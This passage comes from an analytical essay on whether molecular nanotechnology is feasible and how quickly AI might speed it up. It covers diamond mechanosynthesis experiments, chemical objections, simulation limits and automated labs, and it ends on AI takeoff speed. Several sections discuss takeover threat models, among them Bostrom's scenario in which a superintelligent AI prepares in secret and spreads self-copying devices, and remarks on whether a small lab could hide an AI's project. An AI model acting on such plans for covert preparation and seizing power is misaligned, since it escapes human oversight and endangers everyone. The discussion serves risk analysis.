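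*Nanosystems* also probably does not cover the machines in this scenario. According to the supplement, Drexler's technology would include tiny factories that double every hour and systems that copy themselves from sunlight and air. But in *Nanosystems*, the one-hour figure applies to a one-kilogram factory that takes in prepared organic molecules. "Diamondoid bacteria" are closer to the free-standing replicators that Drexler later dropped than to the factory he analysed.

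An assumption that is cautious in one analysis can also have the opposite effect in another. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, Freitas estimated how fast runaway replicators could convert the living world into copies of themselves, and treated the result as the fastest possible rate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that he relied on an assumption from *Nanosystems* that a single radiation strike would disable a machine. This was cautious in Drexler's book because it made the machines harder to build, but in Freitas's calculation it meant that most of each replicator's mass was shielding, which slowed the spread. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that his estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

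Some people who discuss the scenario say it would hardly matter if the protein route failed, because it was only meant as an example. Others answer that if the clearest example an author can find doesn't work, readers should be at least somewhat less confident in the conclusion.

The failure of one route is stronger evidence against the others if they would fail for the same reason. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten routes and a 70% chance that at least one works. If their chances are independent and equal, ruling one out lowers the 70% to 66%. Now suppose rapid manufacturing is equally likely to be generally easy, with each route having a 60% chance, or generally hard, with each having 5%. The overall chance is again 70%, but ruling one out lowers it to 56%. Routes to molecular manufacturing probably resemble the second case, because they all need a small machine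 to build a better one. An AI that relied on ordinary robots wouldn't depend on that step.

### The record of diamond research

In 2023, Titotal, who works on nanoscale simulations, investigated how close anyone was to making "diamondoid bacteria", a phrase that seemed to be Yudkowsky's invention. The closest real research was the Nanofactory Collaboration's work on building diamond with mechanical tools. The collaboration had produced a series of theoretical papers and involved only one experimental team, Philip Moriarty's at Nottingham.

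Moriarty told titotal that his group had given up on diamond after ten months, having produced only a few poorly resolved images. Diamond is too hard for an operator to repair a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Only one group had ever imaged single atoms on diamond with an atomic force microscope. Titotal concluded that the calculations about which tool would best place carbon on diamond were useless in practice as long as nobody could see whether a tool had worked.

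The calculations had also shown that two of the proposed carbon-placing tools would fuse if they met end to end. If the end of one touched the side of another, it would pull hydrogen off the other and be ruined. An operator could keep a few tools apart, but this would be much harder in a factory with billions of them.

Titotal guessed that nanofactories, if they were possible at all, were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. Advocates had been far too optimistic before. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by 2010, and the Nanofactory Collaboration had hoped to be building complex parts in large numbers by 2023. AI would speed up some of the work, but good simulations took days or weeks, and people still had to order parts, prepare samples and work out why experiments had failed. An AI could automate the laboratory, but it would have to build it first, without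 nanotechnology. Titotal thought that the plan would be a poor choice for a hostile AI and that people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping it.

Later experiments have made some of this out of date. Titotal wrote that depositing a single pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard and that the field was "fairly dead". CBN's operators now place carbon pairs reliably on silicon, and the iodine caps on their tools help keep the tools from reacting with each other, at least on a small scale. Moriarty had told titotal that routinely picking up an atom and then dropping it was much more complicated than sliding atoms around. CBN has separate tools for dropping carbon and picking up silicon, but it hasn't reported one that does both.

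Moriarty's other main observation was that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. That is still mostly true. CBN's patterns lie almost flat on the surface, and its four-atom chain is only a small step towards building upward. All of this work was on silicon, so it doesn't resolve his complaints about diamond.

CBN's history also weakens titotal's case that people would notice an AI's attempt. The company had been working on mechanosynthesis for about six years when titotal looked for such research and concluded that hardly anyone was doing it. A reader soon mentioned two or three private efforts. An AI's project might be easier to spot if it needed unusual equipment or many people's help, but a small laboratory can clearly keep its work secret.

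The most common reply to titotal was that the failures of a few human groups are little evidence of what a far better designer could do. One reader imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments, and put their chance of success at perhaps 40%. Another reader defended titotal, arguing that the problems people have met are the only detailed evidence anyone has, whereas those an AI would meet are hypothetical.

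Ten months of trouble in one laboratory can show what kinds of obstacle to expect, though not that something is impossible. CBN's way around one obstacle supports both sides of the argument. Swapping the roles of the tip and the surface was a design idea, and a better designer might have thought of it in an afternoon. But the company then needed years of laboratory work to make the idea succeed, and some of the questions it answered along the way were too close for calculation to settle.

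### Chemical objections to free-living machines

In the same year, the blogger bhauth argued from chemistry that grey goo is unlikely, using the term for self-replicating microscopic machines that outdo living cells by working on different principles. Bhauth went through the proposed differences and concluded that each was either unworkable or something cells already do.

Machines built mostly of metal would run short of material, since even the small amount of iron that algae need is often scarce. Each new layer of metal would also corrode when exposed to air or water. Tiny parts would stick together without liquid inside the machine, and a vacuum would leak whenever material passed in or out. Placing carbon on diamond requires ingredients so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme that made them. A machine in a diamond shell would also have trouble dividing, because it could not remove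 carbon from the shell at low temperature.

Bhauth's main objection is to positional assembly. A machine often has to use the energy of one reaction to drive another, and to detect whether a reaction has happened. According to bhauth, both jobs need flexible molecules like enzymes, which shake too much at ordinary temperatures for a rigid arm to use them to place anything accurately. If the machine needs enzymes, it also needs ribosomes to make them. The arms would then be an addition to an ordinary cell, useful only for making more arms.

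This is a strong argument against a diamond bacterium that has to compete with real ones, but a weaker one against a factory. *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes when food is plentiful, a rate that would be hard to match for any machine that has to make diamond. But people or other machines can supply a factory with purified chemicals, electricity and a good vacuum, and it can be worth running even if it copies itself more slowly than a cell. Readers also complained that bhauth changed only one feature at a time. For example, a dry machine might be unable to use the fuel molecules that power a cell, but its designer could also switch to electricity.

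CBN's tools contradict part of the main objection, because they are rigid, unlike enzymes, and the current through them shows whether a reaction has happened. But they have worked only in a vacuum and at very low temperatures, which supports bhauth's claim about the conditions such tools need. A microscopic machine drifting through the air would have to create those conditions inside itself.

Chemistry seems a much bigger obstacle to free-living replicators than energy supply, although some critics have argued that they would run out of energy. Turning carbon dioxide into diamond takes at least 33 megajoules per kilogram. In full sunlight, a diamond cube one micrometre wide would receive enough energy in about two minutes to make another, or in about three hours if it could use only 1% of the light. Bhauth doesn't claim that any of this makes AI safe, and accepts that a superintelligent AI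 might have other plausible ways of taking over.

### Whether cells are already near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, doubts that cells can be improved much. *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* quotes his claim that cells run close to the Landauer limit and are therefore "pareto-optimal practical nanobots". The Landauer limit is the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A design is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another.

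A rough calculation supports him on the energy needed to follow genetic instructions. A ribosome uses about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of chemical energy to add one amino acid. Choosing one amino acid out of twenty takes about 4.3 bits of information, for which the Landauer minimum is about 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The ribosome therefore uses about 27 times the minimum, and part of the excess goes toward accuracy. No new machine could do this job thousands of times more efficiently unless it avoided erasing information altogether.

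But the scenario doesn't depend on a nanofactory using less energy than a cell. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aircraft can carry loads ten thousand times as heavy as birds can, at more than ten times the speed, and that transistors switch tens of millions of times as fast as neurons. Neither advantage comes from being close to the Landauer limit. A nanofactory would be valuable because it made stiff, precise products to order, even if it wasted more energy than a cell. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* also disputes Cannell's efficiency argument for the brain, the case he has worked out in most detail.

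The two sides also disagree about how good evolution's designs are. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the human eye as bad design, because its nerves run in front of the light-detecting cells and leave a blind spot where they pass through. Cannell replies that this arrangement is, if anything, better than the octopus's, in which the nerves run behind the cells. Even if he is right about the eye, an engineer might be able to improve on the best design evolution could reach, because an engineer can change many genes at once or use a different material.

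How much a different material helps depends on the job. Ordinary diamond cracks at least as easily as bone. Yudkowsky, who often contrasts soft flesh with hard diamond, has said he didn't expect this. But diamond is much stiffer, and stiffness matters much more than resistance to cracking for an arm that has to hold still while it places atoms.

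## What better design can shorten and what still takes experiments

No one in any of the six cases has made a molecular tool that then built a better one. The work stopped at that step for different reasons, and AI has helped with only some of them.

| Case | Starting tool | Product | Next step needed | What limited progress | Has AI eased it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's 1981 proposal | Bacteria that make proteins to order | Designed proteins | Protein machines that build in a tougher material | Design, for about forty years | Yes, for the proteins themselves |
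| The 1992 factory | A small diamondoid machine | Kilogram-sized objects, on paper | That first small machine | Physics that nobody could test without the machine | Barely; simulations of parts run faster |
| The dispute with Smalley | None | Arguments | Measured yields for many kinds of reaction | Measurement | A little; more reactions are cheap to calculate |
| Atom-placing experiments | A silicon probe and tool molecules made in flasks | An 18-atom pattern and four-atom chains | A tool made by another tool | Measurement and money: slow instruments in few laboratories | Little so far, though AI can run a similar microscope |
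| Designed proteins and DNA machines | Cells and made-to-order DNA | Binders, enzymes, arms and motors | Positional assembly of something stiffer | Design at first, now testing, and money for anything that isn't medicine | Greatly for binders, less for enzymes, hardly at all for machines |
| Yudkowsky's AI scenario | Proteins that an AI orders | A nanofactory, so far imaginary | A first machine that takes instructions and builds its successor | Everything in the rows above | Only at the first step |

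Experiments on the soft and hard pathways differ most in how many tests can run at once. On the soft pathway, one protein campaign in 2026 tested 1,320 designs. The published evidence that a hard-pathway tool can place carbon pairs on silicon comes from 351 attempts, which operators made one at a time. But machines on the hard pathway are easier to predict, because the behavior of a small stiff molecule on a clean crystal is much easier to calculate than that of a large floppy one in water.

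Funding affects the pace of both design and experiments. In guessing that nanofactories were at least 60 years away, titotal assumed that research would continue at its current rate, with a handful of small groups doing the work. A government or a large company could speed it up by spending more, with or without better AI.

### A model of the time

A simple model helps to separate the ways in which design could save time:

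total time = tool generations × rounds per generation × (design time + build-and-test time)

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a path has five generations of tools. Each generation needs 20 rounds, and each round takes two weeks of design and two weeks of building and testing.

| Change, added to those above it | Calculation | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 × 20 × 4 weeks | 400 weeks, or 7.7 years |
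| Design becomes instant | 5 × 20 × 2 weeks | 200 weeks, or 3.8 years |
| Each generation needs only four rounds | 5 × 4 × 2 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Each test takes two days | 5 × 4 × 2 days | 40 days |

An infinitely fast designer who still needed 20 rounds would save only half the time. Because the order of the rows affects how large each saving looks, it is fairer to apply each change alone to the original 400 weeks. Instant design then saves 200 weeks, and two-day tests save 171. Cutting the rounds to four saves 320, because each avoided round saves both its design time and its test time.

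That result depends on how long design takes relative to testing. If design took more than four times as long as testing, making design instant would save more time than cutting 20 rounds to four. This was true in the earlier example of design-ahead, where each generation took three years to design and two months to build. Reducing the number of failed rounds saves more only where testing already takes a fair share of the time, as it does in most laboratory work.

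The model also leaves out factors, most of which would push the total above 40 days. A new generation of tools may need new instruments. If setting those up took six months each time, the total would be about 2.6 years, however good the designs were. One very difficult generation could also need far more than the average of four rounds. If four generations took four rounds each and the fifth took a hundred, the total would be 232 days, most of it spent on the fifth. If no design for some generation can work, no number of rounds will be enough.

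A good designer might skip a generation of tools altogether, which saves all the rounds of experiments that generation would have needed. A laboratory can also test many designs in the same round. If each design has a 5% chance of working, testing them one at a time takes 20 rounds on average, but testing 59 together gives a 95% chance that at least one works in the first round. Protein laboratories routinely run tests in parallel like this, but a group with one microscope can't.

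### Whether AI has cut the failed rounds

Protein binders offer the best evidence because enough of them have now been tested to count the results. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two of the company's general-purpose Claude models designed small proteins to stick to 15 targets. The models ran existing specialist design programs with almost no human help, in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, for work that often takes specialists weeks. Two outside companies then made and tested the designs.

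Of the 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and 14 targets had at least one design that bound to them. The success rate ranged from 23% to 35%, depending on the model and on whether it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic compares this with a typical rate of 10–15%, which it calculated from a public collection of designs. This comparison is only rough because the campaign had no control group of designs made by the usual methods. BindCraft had also already averaged about 46% on the targets its developers chose. One target, a protein called RBX1, allows a closer comparison because it had been the subject of an open competition. One model's designs bound to it 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the competitors' entries.

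Doubling the success rate would save few rounds of experiments, because one round would nearly always produce a binder at either rate. The models submitted 30 designs per target in each arm of the campaign. If each design had an independent 12% chance of binding, a batch of 30 would contain at least one binder 98% of the time. At 25%, the figure would be 99.98%.

A target takes extra rounds when every design for it fails for the same reason. Success rates for single targets ranged from zero to 90%. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface that attracts water, clearly bound to it, and two more rounds of the same kind would probably not have helped. For TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, the generally weaker of the two models produced several binders and the stronger one produced none, and the company doesn't know why. The first machines on the soft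 pathway would be new to every designer, so they are more likely to resemble maltose-binding protein than a typical target.

Binding is also the easiest function to design into a protein. The scores designers use to pick out good enzymes still do little better than chance on some tests, so the number of experimental rounds has fallen less for enzymes.

The laboratory tests in this campaign still took weeks. If a round used to take four weeks of design and three of testing, cutting design to two days would shorten the round from seven weeks to a little over three, which is close to the factor of two in the model.

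AI can also shorten parts of the testing. Chemists check a new molecule by nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows what surrounds each of its hydrogen atoms, and by a second method that measures purity and mass. The measurements take only minutes, but interpreting them by hand typically takes half an hour to an hour per sample. Another Claude model worked from the raw files and finished the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes. It put the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because other work came in between. Much of the apparent testing time is this kind of waiting, which an AI dedicated to the task could remove.

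### Why accurate simulation is expensive

If a computer could predict every test result, designers would not need rounds of testing. The laws that govern atoms and electrons are well known, so the obstacle is the amount of calculation.

Electrons repel each other, so where one electron is likely to be depends on where all the others are. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, describing one electron takes 1,000 numbers, one for each point. Describing two takes a million, one for each pair of points. Methane, a molecule of five atoms, has ten electrons and would take about 10³⁰ numbers, far more than any computer can store.

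Practical methods avoid this by approximating. Chemists usually treat one of them, coupled cluster, as the standard of accuracy. Its computing time grows with the seventh power of the size of the system. If a calculation on 20 atoms takes an hour, the same calculation on 200 atoms takes ten million hours, or about 1,100 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 2.7 times as many atoms in the same time. Versions that treat distant electrons more roughly are much faster, but they add further errors.

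Most chemists use density functional theory (DFT) instead. It works with the overall density of electrons, which takes only 1,000 numbers to describe on the coarse grid, however many electrons there are. Computing time grows with roughly the third power of the number of atoms. If the 20-atom calculation again took an hour, the 200-atom one would take six weeks instead of a millennium. More than 90% of all quantum chemistry calculations use DFT, according to *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (Husistein and Reiher, 2026).

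DFT's drawback is that it needs a formula for how electrons avoid one another, and although an exact one exists, nobody knows it. The approximate formulas work partly because their errors cancel, so, as Husistein and Reiher point out, nobody can improve the results systematically. Chemists using coupled cluster can get closer to the truth with more computer time, but with DFT they learn by experience which formula to trust for which job, and they call the result a "gut feeling".

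### What machine-learned force fields add

A force field gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, which a simulation needs to move them. Older force fields used formulas that experts adjusted by hand. A machine-learned force field is a neural network trained on examples calculated with DFT. It calculates the energy by adding up a contribution from each atom, based on the neighbours within a fixed distance, so doubling the number of atoms only doubles the computing time.

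The first machine-learned potentials appeared nearly twenty years ago, but each new material needed thousands of calculations for training. General models have now largely removed that need. UMA, the largest that Husistein and Reiher discuss, was trained on half a billion structures, including metals, drug-sized molecules and catalysts. Its smallest version does about as well as specialised models in most areas without retraining. Husistein and Reiher expect such models to replace DFT as the main tool of computational chemistry in less than ten years.

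Some of this work is close to what mechanosynthesis needs. Weiske, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Statistics makes a difference*, simulated a ring-shaped carbon molecule landing on the same kind of silicon surface that CBN, the Ottawa company, builds on. Direct quantum simulations had covered too few of the possible landings, and their results disagreed with microscope and X-ray data. After retraining a general model on a few thousand snapshots, the team could run 10,000 landings more than 1,000 times faster than before. *Development and application of a machine learning potential for diamond surfaces* (2026) covers diamond sliding against silica and silicon nitride under load. This is similar to the friction problem Richard Jones raised, although a nanofactory's gears would slide diamond against diamond.

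The models are also weak at tasks close to those mechanosynthesis requires. Earlier general models predicted surface energies poorly because they had learned mostly from the interiors of solids. In one comparison of nitrogen compounds on nickel and ruthenium, every model tested needed retraining before it could predict how strongly the compounds stuck to the metals. Some models were also inaccurate for pairs of atoms far from their normal distance, which matters because every mechanosynthetic step stretches a bond until it breaks. Models that include only an atom's near neighbours miss electrical forces from further away. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) lists these long-range forces among the unsolved problems, along with whether the models can find anything outside their training data and how to tell whether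 a model is good.

The half a billion structures also come from DFT calculations, so a network trained on them learns DFT's errors. AlphaFold learned from measured protein structures. Nobody has a comparable collection of measurements for tools that place atoms, and an AI can't produce one without experiments.

It could partly get around this, because chemistry is mostly local. A designer can isolate the 20 or 30 atoms around a reaction site, calculate their energies by coupled cluster, and use the results to correct a faster model. That would probably settle many questions about which of two known bonds is stronger. It is less useful for discovering outcomes nobody thought to calculate, such as the unexplained results in the carbon-placing experiments.

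Running thousands of simulated trials can reveal surprises. In 10,000 trials, an outcome that happens once in a thousand would turn up about ten times. But showing directly that a reaction fails less than once in 100 million attempts would take as many flawless trials in a simulation as in a laboratory.

Calculating the energy barrier to the failure is quicker, but small errors in the barrier greatly change the predicted failure rate. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts changes the rate about 48-fold. At 77 K, where CBN's silicon-removing tool works, the same error changes it more than three-million-fold, so although cooling makes the machine more reliable, it also makes the failure rate harder to predict precisely.

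### Designing what is easy to predict

A designer only needs to predict how the things worth building will behave. Drexler made this argument about protein folding in 1981, and it applies to simulation in general. If a calculation is too rough to determine which of two outcomes is more likely, the designer can look for another molecule in which one outcome is far more likely.

Suppose that calculated differences in bond strength are typically wrong by 0.1 electronvolts. A tool designed with a margin of 0.06 electronvolts would then behave as intended about 73% of the time, and one with a margin of 0.28 electronvolts would do so 99.7% of the time. If a machine needed 20 different reactions and the errors were independent, all 20 would work about once in 600 attempts with the smaller margin and 95% of the time with the larger one. The smaller margin is close to the size of the calculated difference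 for CBN's original carbon-placing tool, which worked even though the calculation slightly favoured failure. The larger is close to what Blue and colleagues gained by changing one atom in the tool's cage. Neither design needed a better simulation, and the second could have been made with a fairly inaccurate one.

Computational chemistry also supports the argument. When researchers used UMA's smallest version to rank the possible shapes of metal complexes, its rankings were reliable for most rigid complexes but less reliable for flexible ones, whose shapes differ in energy by only a few hundredths of an electronvolt.

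So a capable designer could avoid many failed rounds by insisting on wide margins. But wide margins rule out some reactions, and Smalley's best point was that there might already be very few reliable ones. A better designer could search many more candidates for reactions that still qualify, and fast, rough force fields suit that search well. Nobody knows yet whether enough reactions would remain to build a machine.

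The approach also helps least at the start of the path, because first-generation machines on the soft pathway have to bend, bind and let go in water. They do this by having several shapes of nearly equal energy. DNA is the main exception because its pairing rules are simple. Parts larger than a few nanometres are also easier to design. If they are stiff, move slowly and break no bonds, mechanical models that need little computation describe them adequately, so an AI could design many of a nanofactory's beams and gears long before anyone could make them.

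Even a wide margin can't protect against an effect the designer has left out, and finding such effects still takes experiments, though perhaps not many. A very good designer could plausibly hope to need only four rounds of experiments per generation, but one round would be enough only if the designer had left nothing out.

### A microscope that AI runs

The other way to save time is to make each test faster. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues trained an AI system to push carbon monoxide molecules across copper with a scanning tunneling microscope, at about ten degrees above absolute zero (*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, 2025).

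One network, trained on about 100 images that people had labelled, finds the molecules in the microscope's images. A second program assigns each molecule to a target position, and a third plans a path along the rows of copper atoms, where molecules slide most easily. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, then chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip. It receives up to 10 points for bringing a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it there. The team first collected training data with random settings, but few attempts succeeded, so they added trials from a narrower range that experts already knew to work.

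The system arranged 37 molecules in a regular pattern, which made the electrons in the copper behave like those in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. According to AZoNano, this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours, with each move taking roughly a minute. On average, each molecule took about 24 attempts and 40 minutes. The announcement describes more than 25 hours of work without a human operator, but Narasimha and colleagues call the system semi-automated. When the tip changed and molecules started moving the wrong way, a person had to repair the tip.

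For comparison, Pranger, Ramsauer and colleagues describe human experts spending months on such structures and making hundreds of moves by hand, in *Efficient and Safe Molecular Assembly via Reinforcement Learning and Constraint Solving*. The Oak Ridge work saved operator time, but each physical move still takes about a minute. The gain could still be large, because a microscope that someone runs for 40 hours a week is idle for the other 128, and running it continuously would give about four times as many results.

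The task was much easier than mechanosynthesis. The molecules slid over the surface without forming or breaking strong bonds. The program counted a molecule as placed if it came within 0.3 nanometres of its target, which is more than the 0.25 nanometres between neighbouring sites on diamond.

Two details show how much of the work depended on the particular instrument. The spacing between copper atoms is 0.254 nanometres, but the microscope's scale gave 0.226. That error would have put the third molecule in a row out of place by more than the permitted 0.3 nanometres. The team found the problem by placing a few molecules by hand and measuring them, and no calculation from physics would have revealed it. The team also had to retrain the agent after fitting a new tip, and it then chose higher speeds than before, so part of what it had learned evidently applied only to the old tip.

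CBN's method may suit automation better, because its tools are molecules of known structure and each new one should behave like the last. A program could also carry out its routine of repeated approaches and images. An automated version could run thousands of trials of each reaction and supply the measured outcomes that simulations now lack.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can already run complete rounds of protein engineering. In 2024, Philip Romero's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported a system that chose enzyme variants, made them and measured their heat tolerance. Each round took about nine hours, because the robot assembled genes from ready-made pieces instead of ordering new DNA. At that speed, 20 rounds take little more than a week. In four runs, the system found enzymes that tolerated at least 12 °C more than the ones it started with. However, it chose from only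 1,352 possible sequences, and heat tolerance is easy to measure. A molecular machine would need a test of whether it had put the right part in the right place.

Fast experiments are of little use if the laboratory can't tell what it has made. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, tried to make 58 inorganic compounds in 17 days and reported success with 41. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds with different elements mixed at random over the atomic sites, whereas the predicted compounds had each element in its own place. The software that interpreted the measurements apparently couldn't tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one. Atomically precise manufacturing requires each atom to be in its intended place, so a fast laboratory with this weakness would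 pass bad designs on to the next round.

Automated laboratories still cannot do most experiments. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, an article by Hall in Scientific American, quotes the Stanford data scientist James Zou as saying that robots can so far handle "mostly some chemistry experiments". He adds that existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for many researchers. An AI that needed one for an unusual purpose, such as joining protein machines to a vacuum chamber, would first have to get people to design and build it.

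### Where scientists now wait

If AI speeds up design more than testing, untested ideas should accumulate. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 British and American scientists and found signs of this. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk.

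These are respondents' impressions, and the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. The survey also measured the number of hypotheses waiting, but not their quality. A longer queue would slow research down if the ideas were poor, though a laboratory could at least choose the best from a queue of good ones. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that he was optimistic that AI could help with that choice. If it can, laboratories could use the backlog to avoid failed rounds.

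Checking AI output uses up some of the time that AI saves. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on verification. A computer can do much of this checking in mathematics, but in physical fields, as Gamble observes, checking the output means doing the experiment. Close to a third of the physical scientists and engineers said that experiments or data collection were what held them back, compared with nearly a quarter of all those surveyed. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) likewise treats validation as the new bottleneck for research by AI agents.

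The survey covers AI as scientists use it now, but a much more capable system might do all the thinking in a project. Anthropic's economists modelled that case in *How scientists use Claude* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, they estimated that scientific output would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing but only three- to four-fold in chemistry, biology and materials science, where physical work takes about 40% of researchers' time. Even if everybody used the AI of late 2026, the estimated rise in chemistry output was 1.41-fold.

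The three- to four-fold figure probably overstates how much faster a chain of tools could be built. If 40% of the work takes as long as before and the rest takes no time, a single project finishes 2.5 times as fast. The model holds research budgets constant, so the extra output presumably comes from spending the savings on more projects at once. More projects can help find a good design within one generation, but they can't start the next generation before its tools exist. At 2.5 times the speed, the example would take about three years instead of 7.7.

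A real chain might gain even less from faster thinking alone, because the 40% counts the hours people spend working but not the nights they wait for bacteria to grow or a vacuum chamber to pump down. It would gain more if the AI's designs also failed less often, which Radar Digital says the estimate does not fully include.

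## What nanotechnology would change about the speed of an AI takeoff

Building the chain of tools for nanotechnology in three years would be fast engineering, but an AI might become much more capable in far less time. "Takeoff" can mean growth in what an AI can work out, in what it can physically make and do, or in one actor's lead over everyone else. These can happen at very different speeds. An AI could overtake every human scientist within a month and still depend on people for its chips and electricity. A hundred companies could also get nanofactories in the same year without any of them dominating the others.

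Molecular manufacturing would mainly affect physical power and, through it, the size of one actor's lead over another. If two actors have the same technology and double their capacity at the same rate, but one starts earlier, the leader's capacity will be greater by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the head start divided by the doubling time. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*. At that rate a month's head start is hardly noticeable, but it matters enormously if capacity doubles every day.

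| Doubling time | Lead from a one-month head start | Lead from a one-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 0.4% | 5% |
| 1 year | 6% | 2 times as much |
| 1 week | 20 times as much | Limited only by resources |
| 1 day | A billion times as much | Limited only by resources |

A billionfold lead in machinery matters little while both sides have tiny amounts. If the first machine weighs 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and the total mass doubles daily, its owner has about a microgram of machinery after a month. If a rival starts then and grows at the same rate, the leader will have about a million tonnes by the time the rival has one kilogram, provided that supplies of energy and materials have kept up with the growth.

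### Better factories and better computers

The effect on AI ability would be less direct, coming through the loop Drexler described in 1986, in which molecular machinery makes better computers and those computers design better machinery. Open Philanthropy's list of claims from *Nanosystems* includes a computer that performs 10¹⁶ instructions per second per watt. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip from 2024, performs about 4.5 trillion low-precision operations per second per watt. The gap is roughly 2,000-fold, though the two kinds of operation aren't strictly comparable.

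An AI with 2,000 times the computing power wouldn't necessarily do research 2,000 times as fast. In a late 2008 blog debate about AI takeoff, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky guessed that an AI of middling design might need 10,000 times the computing power to find improvements ten times as fast. He had no data to support the guess, but if that pattern held, a 2,000-fold gain in computing power would make the AI about seven times as fast. That would still be a large gain, but, like Drexler's million-fold engineer, it would come too late to speed up work on the first factory.

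Advanced nanotechnology, if it came first, could also bring powerful AI sooner by making computers cheaper. Ben Snodin, then at the research group Rethink Priorities, pointed this out in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022). He guessed that this would happen before nanotechnology changed the balance of weapons. AI is now so far ahead of molecular manufacturing that nanotechnology looks unlikely to come first.

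### Bostrom's ratio and his takeover scenario

The best-known account of takeoff speed is *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading group's guide to the book, gives his central equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to make smarter. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

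While people do all the work, optimization power might stay roughly constant. If recalcitrance is also constant, intelligence would grow linearly. Once the AI does most of the work, optimization power rises with its intelligence, *I*. If that power is *cI* and recalcitrance is a constant *R*, intelligence grows at the rate (*c*/*R*)*I*, which is exponential growth. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, as *rI*, the *I*s cancel and growth is linear again. The equation therefore allows almost any speed, depending on how recalcitrance changes, and there is no agreed unit for measuring recalcitrance.

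Nanotechnology could raise optimization power by supplying computers, but in Bostrom's takeover scenario its main use comes after the AI has become superintelligent. *Superintelligence 8* divides the scenario into four phases. Researchers build an AI that can help improve itself, the AI takes over that work and becomes superintelligent, it prepares in secret, and finally it acts openly. The AI may have six "superpowers", including technology research, which Bostrom imagined it using to spread self-copying devices thinly around the world and activate them all at a chosen moment. He accepted that an AI might instead gain power through politics, finance or hacked weapons, but thought those routes might be slower because they run at the pace of human minds and bodies.

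Bostrom's AI is already superintelligent by the time it builds nanofactories. If molecular manufacturing proved impossible, the AI would lose one means of taking over, but it could still become superintelligent.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether ability would turn into power so readily. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans their spectacular control over the world. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and asked whether a superintelligence might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. A nanofactory would be one answer to Davis, because an AI could use it to turn designs into objects with little help. Without one, the AI would need people or robots to build them.

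*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* (2018) objects on more practical grounds that an AI would first need the factories that make the machine tools that make a nanofactory's parts, along with permits, staff and buildings. A reader replied that self-copying machines with a doubling time of about 100 seconds would make all this unnecessary. But *Nanosystems* claims only that mature production systems could double in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours). The reader also expected the machines to collect uranium from the sea, but another reader pointed out that seawater contains only about 3 micrograms per litre. Collecting each kilogram would therefore mean processing more than 300,000 tonnes of water, however quickly the machines copied themselves.

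### Prompt and delayed returns to thinking

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much further improvement an AI gets from each improvement it makes. He compared this to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

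In Fermi's pile, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones (*k* = 1.0006), and the output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them *k* would have been below 1. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast.

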